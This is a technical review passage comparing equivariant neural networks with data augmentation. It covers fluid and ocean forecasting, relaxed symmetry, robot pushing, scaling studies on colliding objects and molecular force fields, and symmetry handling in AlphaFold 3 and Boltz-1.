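- Scaling replaces $w(x,t)$ with $\lambda\,w(\lambda x,\lambda^2t)$, so the eddies become $\lambda$ times smaller and the velocities $\lambda$ times larger.
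- Magnitude scaling multiplies the stored velocities by $\lambda$ and assumes that the grid spacing has shrunk by $\lambda$ and the time step by $\lambda^2$.

To see why magnitude scaling works, consider a fluid moving at 1 metre per second on a 1-metre grid with one frame per second. It crosses one cell per frame. With $\lambda=2$, it moves at 2 metres per second on a half-metre grid with a frame every quarter of a second, so it still crosses one cell per frame. The frames look the same except that the velocity arrows are twice as long.

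Magnitude scaling was easy to build in. Each layer divides each patch of its input by that patch's range (maximum minus minimum), applies the filter and the nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by the range. For rotation, the researchers tied the weights within each filter. For scaling in space and time, they used layers that stretch the filter by seven factors between 1/3 and 3 as well as sliding it across the map.

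Equivariance to uniform motion is harder to build in. Adding $c$ to every input of a convolution with filter weights $K_j$ adds $c\sum_j K_j$ to the output, so a single-channel layer is equivariant only if its weights sum to 1. A nonlinearity applied to each number separately must satisfy $\sigma(x+c)=\sigma(x)+c$ for every $x$ and $c$. Setting $x=0$ gives $\sigma(c)=c+\sigma(0)$, so it can only add a constant. Wang and colleagues conclude that a convolutional network in which every layer is equivariant to uniform motion is affine, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Such a network cannot model turbulence, where eddies carry one another along.

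Their way round this is to make the filter and the nonlinearity equivariant together instead of separately. For a patch $x_1,\dots,x_k$ with mean $\mu$, the layer computes

$$\mu + \sigma\Big(\sum_j K_j(x_j-\mu)\Big).$$

Adding $c$ to the patch raises $\mu$ by $c$ and leaves the deviations unchanged, so the output rises by $c$ for any filter and nonlinearity. For example, the patch $(4,6)$ has mean 5 and deviations $(-1,1)$. The filter $(2,1)$ maps these deviations to $-1$, the ReLU maps $-1$ to 0, and adding the mean back gives 5. The patch $(14,16)$ gives 15. The layer is not affine, because $(4,6)$ gives 5 and $(6,4)$ gives 6, but their midpoint $(5,5)$ gives 5 instead of 5.5. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to its input, which already contains the constant, so the block does not add $\mu$ back.

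This covers only part of the physical symmetry. An observer moving at constant velocity would also see the eddies drift, so the full transformation is $w(x-ct,t)+c$. The layer handles the added constant but not the drift, and the test data were also changed only by adding the constant.

### Convection with transformed test data

The simulated fluid lies between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Wang and colleagues cut each wide frame into seven windows of $64\times64$ pixels and split the data by time into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. They used the standard image architectures ResNet and U-Net, which forecast up to ten steps ahead by taking their own output as the next input. They used a separate equivariant version of each network for each symmetry.

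They then transformed the test set by adding random constants between $-1$ and 1, multiplying the velocities by random factors between 0 and 2, rotating the maps by random quarter-turns, or rescaling them by factors between 1/5 and 2. The table gives root-mean-square errors in the paper's units, averaged over five training runs.

| Test data | ResNet, plain | ResNet, augmented | ResNet, equivariant | U-Net, plain | U-Net, augmented | U-Net, equivariant |
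|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.67 | not reported | 0.65–0.71 | 0.64 | not reported | 0.67–0.69 |
| Constant added | 2.94 | 1.10 | 0.71 | 2.27 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Magnitude changed | 4.30 | 1.54 | 0.67 | 3.59 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Rotated | 3.46 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Rescaled | 1.96 | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 0.90 |

On unchanged data, building in a symmetry made no clear difference to this error. On transformed data, the plain networks' errors were 2.6 to 6.4 times as large as on unchanged data. Augmentation removed most of the increase, and the equivariant networks removed more. The gap between augmented and equivariant networks was widest for changes of magnitude. For the U-Net with an added constant, the gap was within the noise, since the augmented network's error varied by 0.28 between runs.

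Augmentation could probably have done better than it did in this experiment. The augmented training set was three times the size of the original, or about two transformed copies per example. Two copies cover little of a continuous group, and drawing a new transformation at every training step, as is usual, would have covered more. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the networks lacked the capacity to learn both the symmetry and the fluid's motion, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

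Equivariance also helped when there was no shift. Wang and colleagues randomly transformed both the training and the test samples, so that each had an unknown frame of reference. The equivariant ResNets had 34% lower error on average than plain ones, with the largest reduction (50%) for magnitude and the smallest (20%) for scale.

The equivariance error was zero for uniform motion and magnitude, but the built-in rotation and scaling symmetries were only approximate. In the ResNet, the error fell from 5.90 to 1.19 for rotation and from 1.66 to 0.58 for scaling. A quarter-turn maps a square pixel grid exactly onto itself, so interpolation cannot explain the remaining rotation error. Layers that shrink the map by keeping every second pixel are a common cause of such errors.

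The rotated test set is also physically odd, because rotating the data turns the direction of gravity, which drives both the convection and the rising plume. This is like tilting the camera, which an equivariant network handles correctly, but the network has no such guarantee if someone tilts the tank instead. Wang and colleagues note that the symmetry also acts on external forces and boundaries, and that the system is strictly symmetric only if the symmetry leaves these unchanged.

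The energy spectrum, used here to measure physical realism, is how much of the fluid's energy belongs to eddies of each size. On rotated data, the plain U-Net's spectrum error was 0.91, lower than the equivariant network's 1.16 and the augmented network's 1.24, even though its velocities were by far the worst. This can happen because a forecast can have the right mixture of eddy sizes but put the eddies in the wrong places.

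### Ocean currents and the size of the gain

Test data from real oceans don't need to be transformed to create a distribution shift, because currents already vary between regions and over time. Wang and colleagues trained networks on currents from parts of the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific Oceans in 2016 and 2017. They tested them on later dates and on a region of the South Pacific not used in training. The currents came from a reanalysis, which combines observations with an ocean model.

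| Network | Error, later dates | Error, new region |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, plain | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| ResNet, augmented (four symmetries) | 0.70–0.97 | 0.69–0.92 |
| ResNet, equivariant (four symmetries) | 0.63–0.69 | 0.68–0.70 |
| U-Net, plain | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| U-Net, augmented (four symmetries) | 0.68–0.79 | 0.67–0.77 |
| U-Net, equivariant (four symmetries) | 0.63–0.68 | 0.66–0.69 |

The equivariant networks had lower errors than the plain ones, but the gains were at most 11% and often smaller than the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues write that equivariant models beat augmented ones in all cases, but for rotation in the new region, the augmented ResNet had a slightly lower error (0.69) than the equivariant one (0.70). The energy spectrum gives stronger evidence that symmetry helps. The rotation-equivariant ResNet's spectrum error was 0.43 on later dates and 0.28 in the new region,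 compared with 0.83 and 0.75 for the plain ResNet.

The plain networks did almost as well in the South Pacific as on later dates, so the new region was a mild shift for them. Data from several oceans already includes currents in many directions, so a network trained on it gains less from a built-in symmetry.

Two years later, the same researchers tested ocean current forecasts again, using 2021 data from another part of the Pacific and searching over training settings for every network. An ordinary convolutional network had an error of 0.52 on later dates and 0.46 in new regions, compared with 0.51 and 0.45 for a rotation-equivariant one. The best of eleven networks reached 0.50 and 0.42. They concluded that all the networks performed about equally well. The two studies used different data, so their errors are not directly comparable, but the later result weakens the case that symmetry makes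 ocean forecasts more accurate when the data have not been transformed.

Results on global weather are more favourable. The 2026 spherical network that treats wind as a vector field had about 26% lower root-mean-square error than its scalar counterpart. This compares two architectures, so it provides little evidence about augmentation.

### Networks that relax the symmetry

The later ocean test appeared in a paper on flows that follow a symmetry only roughly. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, first show how much an exactly equivariant model must lose. If $f$ is the true map and the transformations preserve lengths, the model's errors at $x$ and at $gx$ must add up to at least

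$$\|f(gx) - g f(x)\|,$$

because the model's two predictions are exact transformed copies of each other and the true answers are not. One of the two errors is therefore at least half this size. If hills make the true wind depart from the symmetry by 0.2 metres per second on some map, the equivariant forecaster is wrong by at least 0.1 on that map or its rotated copy. This is a limit on the worst case, and the average loss can be much smaller if large departures are rare.

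Their remedy loosens the weight sharing. In the layer with four temperature stations, the weight from station $n$ to station $m$ depended only on the offset between them. The relaxed layer uses

$$W_{mn} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l(n)\,\psi_l(n-m),$$

where each $\psi_l$ is an ordinary shared pattern of four weights and $w_l(n)$ is a factor for each input station. With $L=1$, the layer multiplies each reading by its station's own factor and then applies the weight-shared layer. A factor of 0.9 in the east might suit a thermometer in the shade of a hill. With $L=4$, the layer can represent any $4\times4$ matrix. If the factors are the same at all stations, the symmetry is exact again.

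Training starts from equal factors and penalises differences between them, so the network breaks the symmetry only where the data support this. Similarly, in the earlier linear example, keeping a fraction of the estimated deviation from symmetry gave a lower risk than keeping all or none of it. The researchers usually got the best forecasts with $L=3$. They also built a version for steerable filters, in which the weights may vary with position inside the filter.

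To test the idea, Wang and colleagues simulated smoke plumes with deliberately broken symmetry. In the rotation dataset, the position of the smoke inlet and the direction of the buoyant force rotated together in quarter-turns, but the strength of the force depended on the position. The networks took ten frames as input and forecast 20 steps ahead.

| Network on smoke with rough rotational symmetry | Error, later times | Error, new simulations |
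|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| Exactly rotation-equivariant | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Relaxed steerable network | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Although the symmetry was imperfect, imposing it exactly worked better than ignoring it, and relaxing it worked better still. A similar relaxation of translation symmetry cut the error on later times from 0.94 to 0.71. The researchers also measured equivariance errors on ten small datasets with different amounts of asymmetry. The exact network's equivariance error was always zero, while the relaxed network's was closest to the data's. Some of this match follows from accuracy, because a model whose error never exceeds $e$ must have a worst-case equivariance error within $2e$ of the true map's.

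The differences were smaller on measurements of real turbulent jets at NASA. An ordinary convolutional network had an error of 0.22 on later times and 0.23 in new parts of the jet. A network with exact rotation equivariance had errors of 0.21 and 0.27, so in new parts of the jet it was no better than the ordinary network and perhaps worse. Relaxing the rotation equivariance reduced the errors to 0.17 and 0.16. Relaxation made little difference for scaling, where the exact network had errors of 0.15 and 0.16 and the relaxed one 0.14 and 0.15.

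The 2022 comparisons leave out augmentation. On data with approximate symmetry, a plain network trained on rotated copies would learn from some wrong labels, but it could also learn to treat the original orientation differently. These experiments don't show whether it would do better or worse than a relaxed network.

### Training on a slice of orientations

The fluid researchers transformed their test data at random. Hongbo Wang (not Rui Wang) instead trained networks on a slice of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees, and measured the error separately in the others. The networks predict an object's next state from its present state and a robot's action. The tasks include synthetic point clouds, logged movements of a real robot arm, and PushT, a simulator in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block.

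The table shows the error on unseen orientations divided by the error on seen ones. For the simulated tasks, the unseen error is from the worst unseen group of orientations, and for the robot arm it is an average over random rotations.

| Task | Equivariant network | Plain network, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| PushT, object positions given | 1.00 | 16.2 |
| PushT, learned internal description | 1.00 | 12.7 |
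| Three-dimensional point clouds | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Logged robot-arm movements | 1.00 | 11.4 |

The column of ones follows from the equal-risk argument. The plain networks did not fail uniformly. In PushT, the plain network still predicted the pusher's position well in new orientations, with an error of 0.089 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1, but its error on the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33. The pusher moves almost linearly with the command, and a nearly linear rule extrapolates well, but the plain network has to learn how the block turns separately for each direction.

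Error ratios can mislead when the starting error is high. With a learned internal representation, the plain network's error in PushT was already 1.14 on the orientations it had trained on, which is worse than predicting no change. The equivariant network's error was 0.26 at every orientation. The robot-arm test is limited in a different way, because Wang rotated the logged data afterwards, so no arm had to move in an unfamiliar orientation. The rule linking a command to the arm's displacement is also symmetric by construction.

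On other synthetic tasks, augmentation over all orientations reduced the plain network's ratio from 67 to 1.06 in two dimensions and from 951 to 1.46 in three, which removed nearly all of the failure. Because the tasks differ, these ratios aren't comparable with the 12.7 and 17.2 in the table. Augmentation with rotations covering only 180 degrees left the ratio at about 30 for the smallest network and dataset and 49 for the largest, because more capacity and data improved performance on the covered half faster than on the other half.

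More training data from the same limited range of orientations did not solve the problem either. When Wang trained the plain network on point clouds until it converged, its error over all orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples, then rose to 0.96 with 8,192. The network fitted the orientations it had seen more closely but extrapolated worse to the others. When he added full rotation augmentation, its error over all orientations eventually fell below the equivariant network's as the data grew. Its equivariance error stayed about 400,000 times larger than the equivariant network's, but a forecaster who cares only about accuracy might well choose the augmented network.

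The equivariant network was less accurate than the plain network on orientations seen in training. With 512 training examples on the point clouds, its error was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the plain network. The equivariant network had 16,856 weights and the plain one 124,512. In a task with two interacting objects, the simple equivariant layers could not compute the product of vectors that determines the torque, and adding an equivariant layer that can compute it recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

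### Planning with the learned model

Forecasts of the next state matter most when a robot uses them to choose actions. In closed-loop control, a planner simulates many candidate pushes with the learned model, the robot carries out the best one, and the planner repeats the process from the observed result. Small differences in the forecasts can change which push the planner selects.

For the robot's errors to be the same in every orientation, the planner has to respect the symmetry too. Wang gave the planner a circular limit on the size of a push, since a square limit allows longer pushes along the diagonals. He ran 48 PushT tasks in seen and unseen orientations. With the equivariant model, the average error in the block's final angle was the same in both, and the largest change on any task was under 0.0001 degrees. With the plain model, the average error was 3.7 degrees higher in unseen orientations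 (95% interval 1.5 to 6.0).

When the planner had a square limit, the equivariant model's errors changed by up to 34 degrees on individual tasks, though the average change was close to zero. So an exactly equivariant forecaster does not make the whole system equivariant.

Wang included augmentation in a separate closed-loop test with point clouds, using 288 tasks over three training runs:

| Model used by the planner | Unseen error divided by seen error |
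|---|---|
| Plain, no augmentation | 1.401 |
| Plain, full rotation augmentation | 1.071 |
| Equivariant | 1.000 |

The interval for the augmented model, 1.008 to 1.119, barely excludes 1. A robot whose error is 15 degrees in familiar orientations would have an error of about 16 degrees in unfamiliar ones. There is some evidence, though modest, that exact symmetry improves control more than augmentation does. Wang does not claim an advantage in success rates, because both the equivariant and the plain model seldom met the position and angle targets together.

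All these experiments used small networks and ran on a laptop. Most of the synthetic worlds used the same type of equivariant operations as the network's layers, which favours the equivariant model's accuracy. Neither limitation affects that model's equal accuracy across orientations, which follows from the symmetry alone.

### Which shifts the experiments tested

The forecasting theory compares upper bounds for the two methods. The experiments agree with it in one respect, since equivariant networks had lower errors than augmented ones on transformed data in every fluid comparison, though not always by more than the noise. But tests with random rotations measure the average risk over the group, which is the case that suits augmentation best. Only Hongbo Wang's worst-orientation tests approximate the harder case of a single unfamiliar orientation, and the augmented networks' ratios in those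 tests, 1.06 and 1.46, were far below the worst-case bound.

The ocean, smoke and jet experiments each tested networks on later dates, so they included real change over time. In the theory, the discrepancy, which is the gap between past and future risk, is needed to predict how much a symmetry should help with that change. None of these papers measured it, or compared the error on later dates with the error on fresh data from the training period. The small gains on later ocean dates fit the argument that symmetry does not help with drift that leaves the orbit, but they would also fit a very small drift.

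The datasets also contain too few independent trajectories for the bounds to be informative, because the corrected forecasting bound counts each whole trajectory as one example. The smoke experiments use 32 of 40 simulations for training, so at 95% confidence the bound's term for chance is already 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The seven windows of the convection tank show neighbouring parts of one fluid, so they do not count as seven independent trajectories. The bounds therefore cannot predict the errors in these experiments or be confirmed by them.

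In theory, equivariant networks should help most when the data drift along the orbit, as with the ocean current that turned by one degree a day. One could test this by training on a flow whose main direction turns steadily, with a fresh random rotation for each augmented example, and then forecasting the following weeks. None of the three research efforts included such an experiment.

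## Rigid bodies and molecules at large scale

The robot-pushing experiments used networks small enough to train on a laptop. Many researchers expect built-in symmetry to matter less as networks and datasets grow, because a large network with enough data can learn the symmetry. Several groups have tested this on rigid bodies and molecules, with models of up to a billion weights, and reached different conclusions.

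### Colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared a standard transformer with GATr, a transformer equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Each simulated scene contains three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. The network receives the objects' surfaces as triangle meshes at two moments and predicts their positions at the next. The direction of gravity turns with the scene, so the task is exactly symmetric. GATr closely follows the standard transformer's design, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of symmetry. Neither model depends on the order of the triangles.

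The researchers trained both models with budgets of $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, and for each budget tried several combinations of the number of weights $N$ and the number of training triangles $D$. They fitted the test loss with

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

Training takes about $C = \xi ND$ operations, where $\xi$ is 6 for the plain transformer and 61 for GATr, which uses each weight more often. Choosing the best $N$ and $D$ for each budget gives a loss proportional to $C^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$:

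$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

The equivariant model's loss was about half the plain model's across the budgets tested. In the fitted formulas, the ratio of the plain model's loss to the equivariant model's falls slightly, from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the gap may not be closing. If the formulas held indefinitely, the curves would meet near $10^{27}$ operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested.

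The plain model needs about 13 times as many operations to halve its loss, so a factor of two in loss represents a lot of computation. However, the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently, and two models with the same operation count could differ tenfold in training time. A tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the equivariant model's advantage.

In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed training computation at $10^{18}$ operations and varied the number of distinct scenes from about 370 to 37 million. Without augmentation, the plain transformer fell further behind the equivariant model as the data shrank. With fresh random transformations on each pass, it matched the equivariant model on small datasets after thousands of passes. When each scene was used only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant model kept its lead. Augmentation therefore made up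 for scarce data but not for limited computation. They report no test on scenes from a shifted distribution.

### Force fields for molecules

A neural force field predicts a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on 34 million examples from the OMol25 dataset in a single pass. All four pass messages between neighbouring atoms but differ in how they handle geometry.

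| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent $\gamma$ | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Raw relative positions, no rotation constraint | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Tensors that capture finer angular detail than vectors | 0.403 | 5.6 times |

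Here the gap widened with scale. By the fitted formulas, the plain network's loss is 2.4 times eSEN's at $10^{16}$ operations and 4.4 times at $10^{17}$. The ordering was the same when the researchers measured computation in GPU hours, which accounts for the equivariant networks' slower operations.

Neither data augmentation nor averaging over rotations improved the plain network's exponent for computation. Training on five extra rotated copies of each molecule multiplied the computation by six and left the exponent at about 0.14. In a separate test with 100 passes over 1% of the data, the plain network overfitted without augmentation, and augmentation restored the original exponent. Averaging a trained network's outputs over random rotations lowered the loss slightly, with little further gain beyond about 32 rotations.

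These results are the strongest evidence that built-in symmetry matters more at scale, but symmetry is not the only difference between the networks. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, a much larger difference than that between the plain network and EGNN. Richer geometric features may therefore explain much of the gain. Brehmer and colleagues compared two more similar architectures and found that the gap between them stayed at a roughly constant factor instead of widening.

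Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested on molecules held out from the same dataset, so there was no deliberate distribution shift. The difference in exponents persisted on a more varied set that included biomolecules and metal complexes, where the test and training molecules again came from the same pool.

### How much of the loss comes from imperfect symmetry

Shen and colleagues measured how well augmented networks learn rotations by computing the share of the loss due to imperfect symmetry, which is the fraction that output averaging would remove. For example, if averaging lowers the held-out loss from 0.50 to 0.49, the share is 2%.

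In all three molecular tasks, this share fell to at most 2% within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. In some cases it rose again later:

| Network | Task | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | Forces on atoms | Usually below 0.1% |
| Proteína | Generating protein backbones from noise | Up to about 6% after a million steps |
| VoxMol | Removing noise from 3D images of molecules | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

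The increase for VoxMol occurred because its symmetry error levelled off while the rest of its error kept falling, not because the network lost the symmetry it had learned.

The early drop in symmetry error occurred in networks with 1 million to 400 million weights, even with only 500 training molecules. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the loss. Early in training, the curvature of the symmetry part of the loss varied 10 to 1,000 times less between directions than that of the main part, which lets gradient descent reduce the symmetry part faster. But when EScAIP trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, its symmetry error rose again towards the end.

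EScAIP's hidden features do not change under rotation. Its last layer predicts a force by summing the directions to neighbouring atoms, after multiplying their $x$, $y$ and $z$ components by factors from three separate sets of weights. If the three sets are equal, the network is exactly equivariant, so it has little left to learn about the symmetry. Proteína and VoxMol lack this advantage but learned the symmetry about as quickly.

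These results support augmentation on practical grounds. Equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, so a plain network trained with augmentation may reach a lower loss in the same GPU time, even if imperfect symmetry adds 2% to its loss.

However, the share includes only what output averaging could recover, and building in the symmetry can gain more. In the earlier high-dimensional kernel regression, averaging gave almost no improvement, while symmetric training learned more of the target from the same data. In the force-field results, averaging also barely helped the plain network, and eSEN was still several times more accurate.

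The share is an average over rotations and molecules, so it does not bound the error at any one orientation. A share of 2% could come entirely from 1% of orientations, and ten random rotations of a molecule would miss that 1% about nine times in ten. Such a narrow failure is unlikely because networks are usually smooth enough, and estimates from five to ten rotations were stable, but the measurement cannot rule it out. Nor can it rule out failures concentrated in rare molecules. The held-out molecules came from the same collections as the training data, so the 2% figure does not apply to unfamiliar chemistry.

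### Large models without built-in rotations

The strongest recent case for leaving rotations out comes from Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They first estimate how many transformed copies a network would need in order to learn each symmetry, at a resolution of 0.1 ångström (one ångström is about the size of a small atom):

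- Reflection through a point needs two copies.
- Rotations need about 20,000, for atoms 4 ångströms from the centre.
- Shifts of a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide need about a million.
- Reorderings of 30 neighbouring atoms need $30!$, or about $3\times10^{32}$.

Their network, PET, therefore builds in shifts and reorderings and learns rotations from data. The figure for rotations is too low because it counts only the directions in which one atom can lie. Including turns about that direction raises it to about 5 million, more than the figure for shifts that they call impractical. Networks learn rotations within 10,000 steps, so they evidently do not need to see a full grid of them.

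A PET model with 730 million weights did as well as the best equivariant networks on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals. It scored 0.924 for identifying them, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, and had the lowest error on a measure of crystal vibrations. These scores use PET outputs averaged over rotations, but the averaging made a noticeable difference only to the predicted atomic positions. The test crystals come from a separate collection, so their chemistry may differ from that of the training data.

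On SPICE, a set of drug-like molecules and protein fragments, a PET model with 190 million weights had a lower energy error than eSEN on all seven test subsets and a lower force error on all but two, water and amino acids surrounded by water. PET made three times as many passes over the training data as eSEN, though Bigi and colleagues estimate from the models' running speeds that the two took similar computation to train. The test subsets come from the same dataset as the training data.

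Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, went further and removed the rule that atoms exchange messages only with their neighbours. They trained an ordinary transformer with a billion weights on four million OMol25 examples, using random rotations, and compared it with a 6-million-weight eSEN trained with a similar budget of about $10^{20}$ operations. The test molecules had chemical compositions outside the training distribution, so the shift was in chemistry, not orientation.

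| Measure | Plain transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time per prediction, 100 atoms (ms) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer was faster and slightly more accurate on energies, but its force errors were 41% larger. The forces it predicted for a rotated molecule had an average cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original predictions after the same rotation. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, so the two sets of forces can still differ noticeably in direction.

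Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that a plain transformer hardly learned on this kind of task. Kreiman and colleagues first trained theirs to predict rounded values and then the exact ones, and they had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable. The earlier failure was probably due more to the training method than to a fundamental limit.

If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fitted curves held up to $10^{20}$ operations, a plain network's loss would be about 27 times eSEN's. The transformer's force error was only 1.4 times eSEN's. The two comparisons use different losses and data, and the 6-million-weight eSEN may have been too small for that budget. Still, the difference suggests that the exponent of 0.14 describes one plain message-passing network, not all networks without built-in rotational symmetry.

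### When a small symmetry error changes the result

Even a low average error can change the outcome of a calculation that uses the model repeatedly. Bigi and colleagues show this with titanium. In the body-centred cubic form, each atom sits at the centre of a cube of neighbours. This arrangement is unstable at low temperature, but an exactly equivariant model predicts zero force on every atom and equal stress in all directions, so a search for the lowest-energy structure that starts there stays there. PET's stress is very slightly unequal, which is enough to move the search to a different arrangement, close to face-centred cubic.

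The researchers think this change could be useful, because the crystal moves to a more stable form. But an automatic workflow designed for the original crystal would then analyse a different one. Averaging over rotations only delayed the change, while removing the force components that break the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

They also ran such searches on 256,963 crystals. With a strict tolerance of 0.01 ångström, 70% kept their original symmetry when the model derived forces from its predicted energy, but only 16% did when it predicted forces directly. Averaging over rotations and reflections raised the 16% to 77%, and loosening the tolerance to 0.1 ångström raised it to 81%. Force errors alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

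### AlphaFold 3 and later structure predictors

The best-known move away from built-in rotation symmetry is in protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 placed atoms with a transformer equivariant to rotations and shifts (*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*). AlphaFold 3 instead starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step, using a network without built-in rotation symmetry (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024). AlphaFold 3 randomly rotates and shifts the noisy positions in both training and prediction.

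The AlphaFold 3 paper gives two reasons for the overall redesign: handling many kinds of molecule without special cases, and observations of how AlphaFold 2 performed with different modifications. AlphaFold 2 relied on reference frames specific to amino acids and on torsion angles, which describe how an amino acid's side chain twists about its bonds. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction* (2026), working directly with atom coordinates lets AlphaFold 3 also cover general small molecules. These reasons mainly concern simplicity and breadth, while the arguments from speed and scaling come from the work on force fields and learned rotations. AlphaFold 3 also replaced the main part of the network and greatly reduced the processing of related protein sequences, so its accuracy does not show what dropping the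 symmetry gained or lost.

Boltz-1, a later predictor in the same style, kept the unconstrained network but changed how it generates structures. AlphaFold 3's training loss first rotates and shifts the true structure to fit the prediction as closely as possible, so the loss does not penalise a prediction for being in the wrong orientation. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* points out that a network could then reach almost zero loss by always returning a protein in one fixed orientation.

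Such a network would fail when generating a structure. Each step moves the atoms part of the way from their current positions towards the predicted ones. If the current structure is rotated a half-turn from the predicted one, each atom moves towards the opposite side of the rotation axis, and at the halfway point the protein has collapsed onto the axis. The training data contained no such shapes, so the network could return anything for them. Boltz-1 therefore aligns the current structure with the prediction before each move.

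Proteína, the protein generator that Shen and colleagues tested, also uses a plain transformer similar to AlphaFold 3's. Its symmetry share was up to 6%.

Randomly rotating the input at prediction time, as AlphaFold 3 does, also protects against unfamiliar orientations. Suppose the model applies a random rotation $h$ to its input and undoes it on the output. If the loss is unchanged by rotation, the expected loss on an input $gx$ is

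$$\mathbb{E}_h\,\ell\big(f(hgx),\,hgy\big),$$

which equals the average loss over all orientations, whatever $g$ is. A test set in one bad orientation therefore has the same expected loss as a randomly oriented one, at the price of a single run per prediction. Bigi and colleagues recommend the same method for simulations of moving atoms, with a new rotation at every time step so that errors do not build up over time. An individual prediction can still be unlucky, and the method does nothing for unfamiliar molecules, on which the average over orientations may itself be high. Exact equivariance gives no accuracy guarantee there either.
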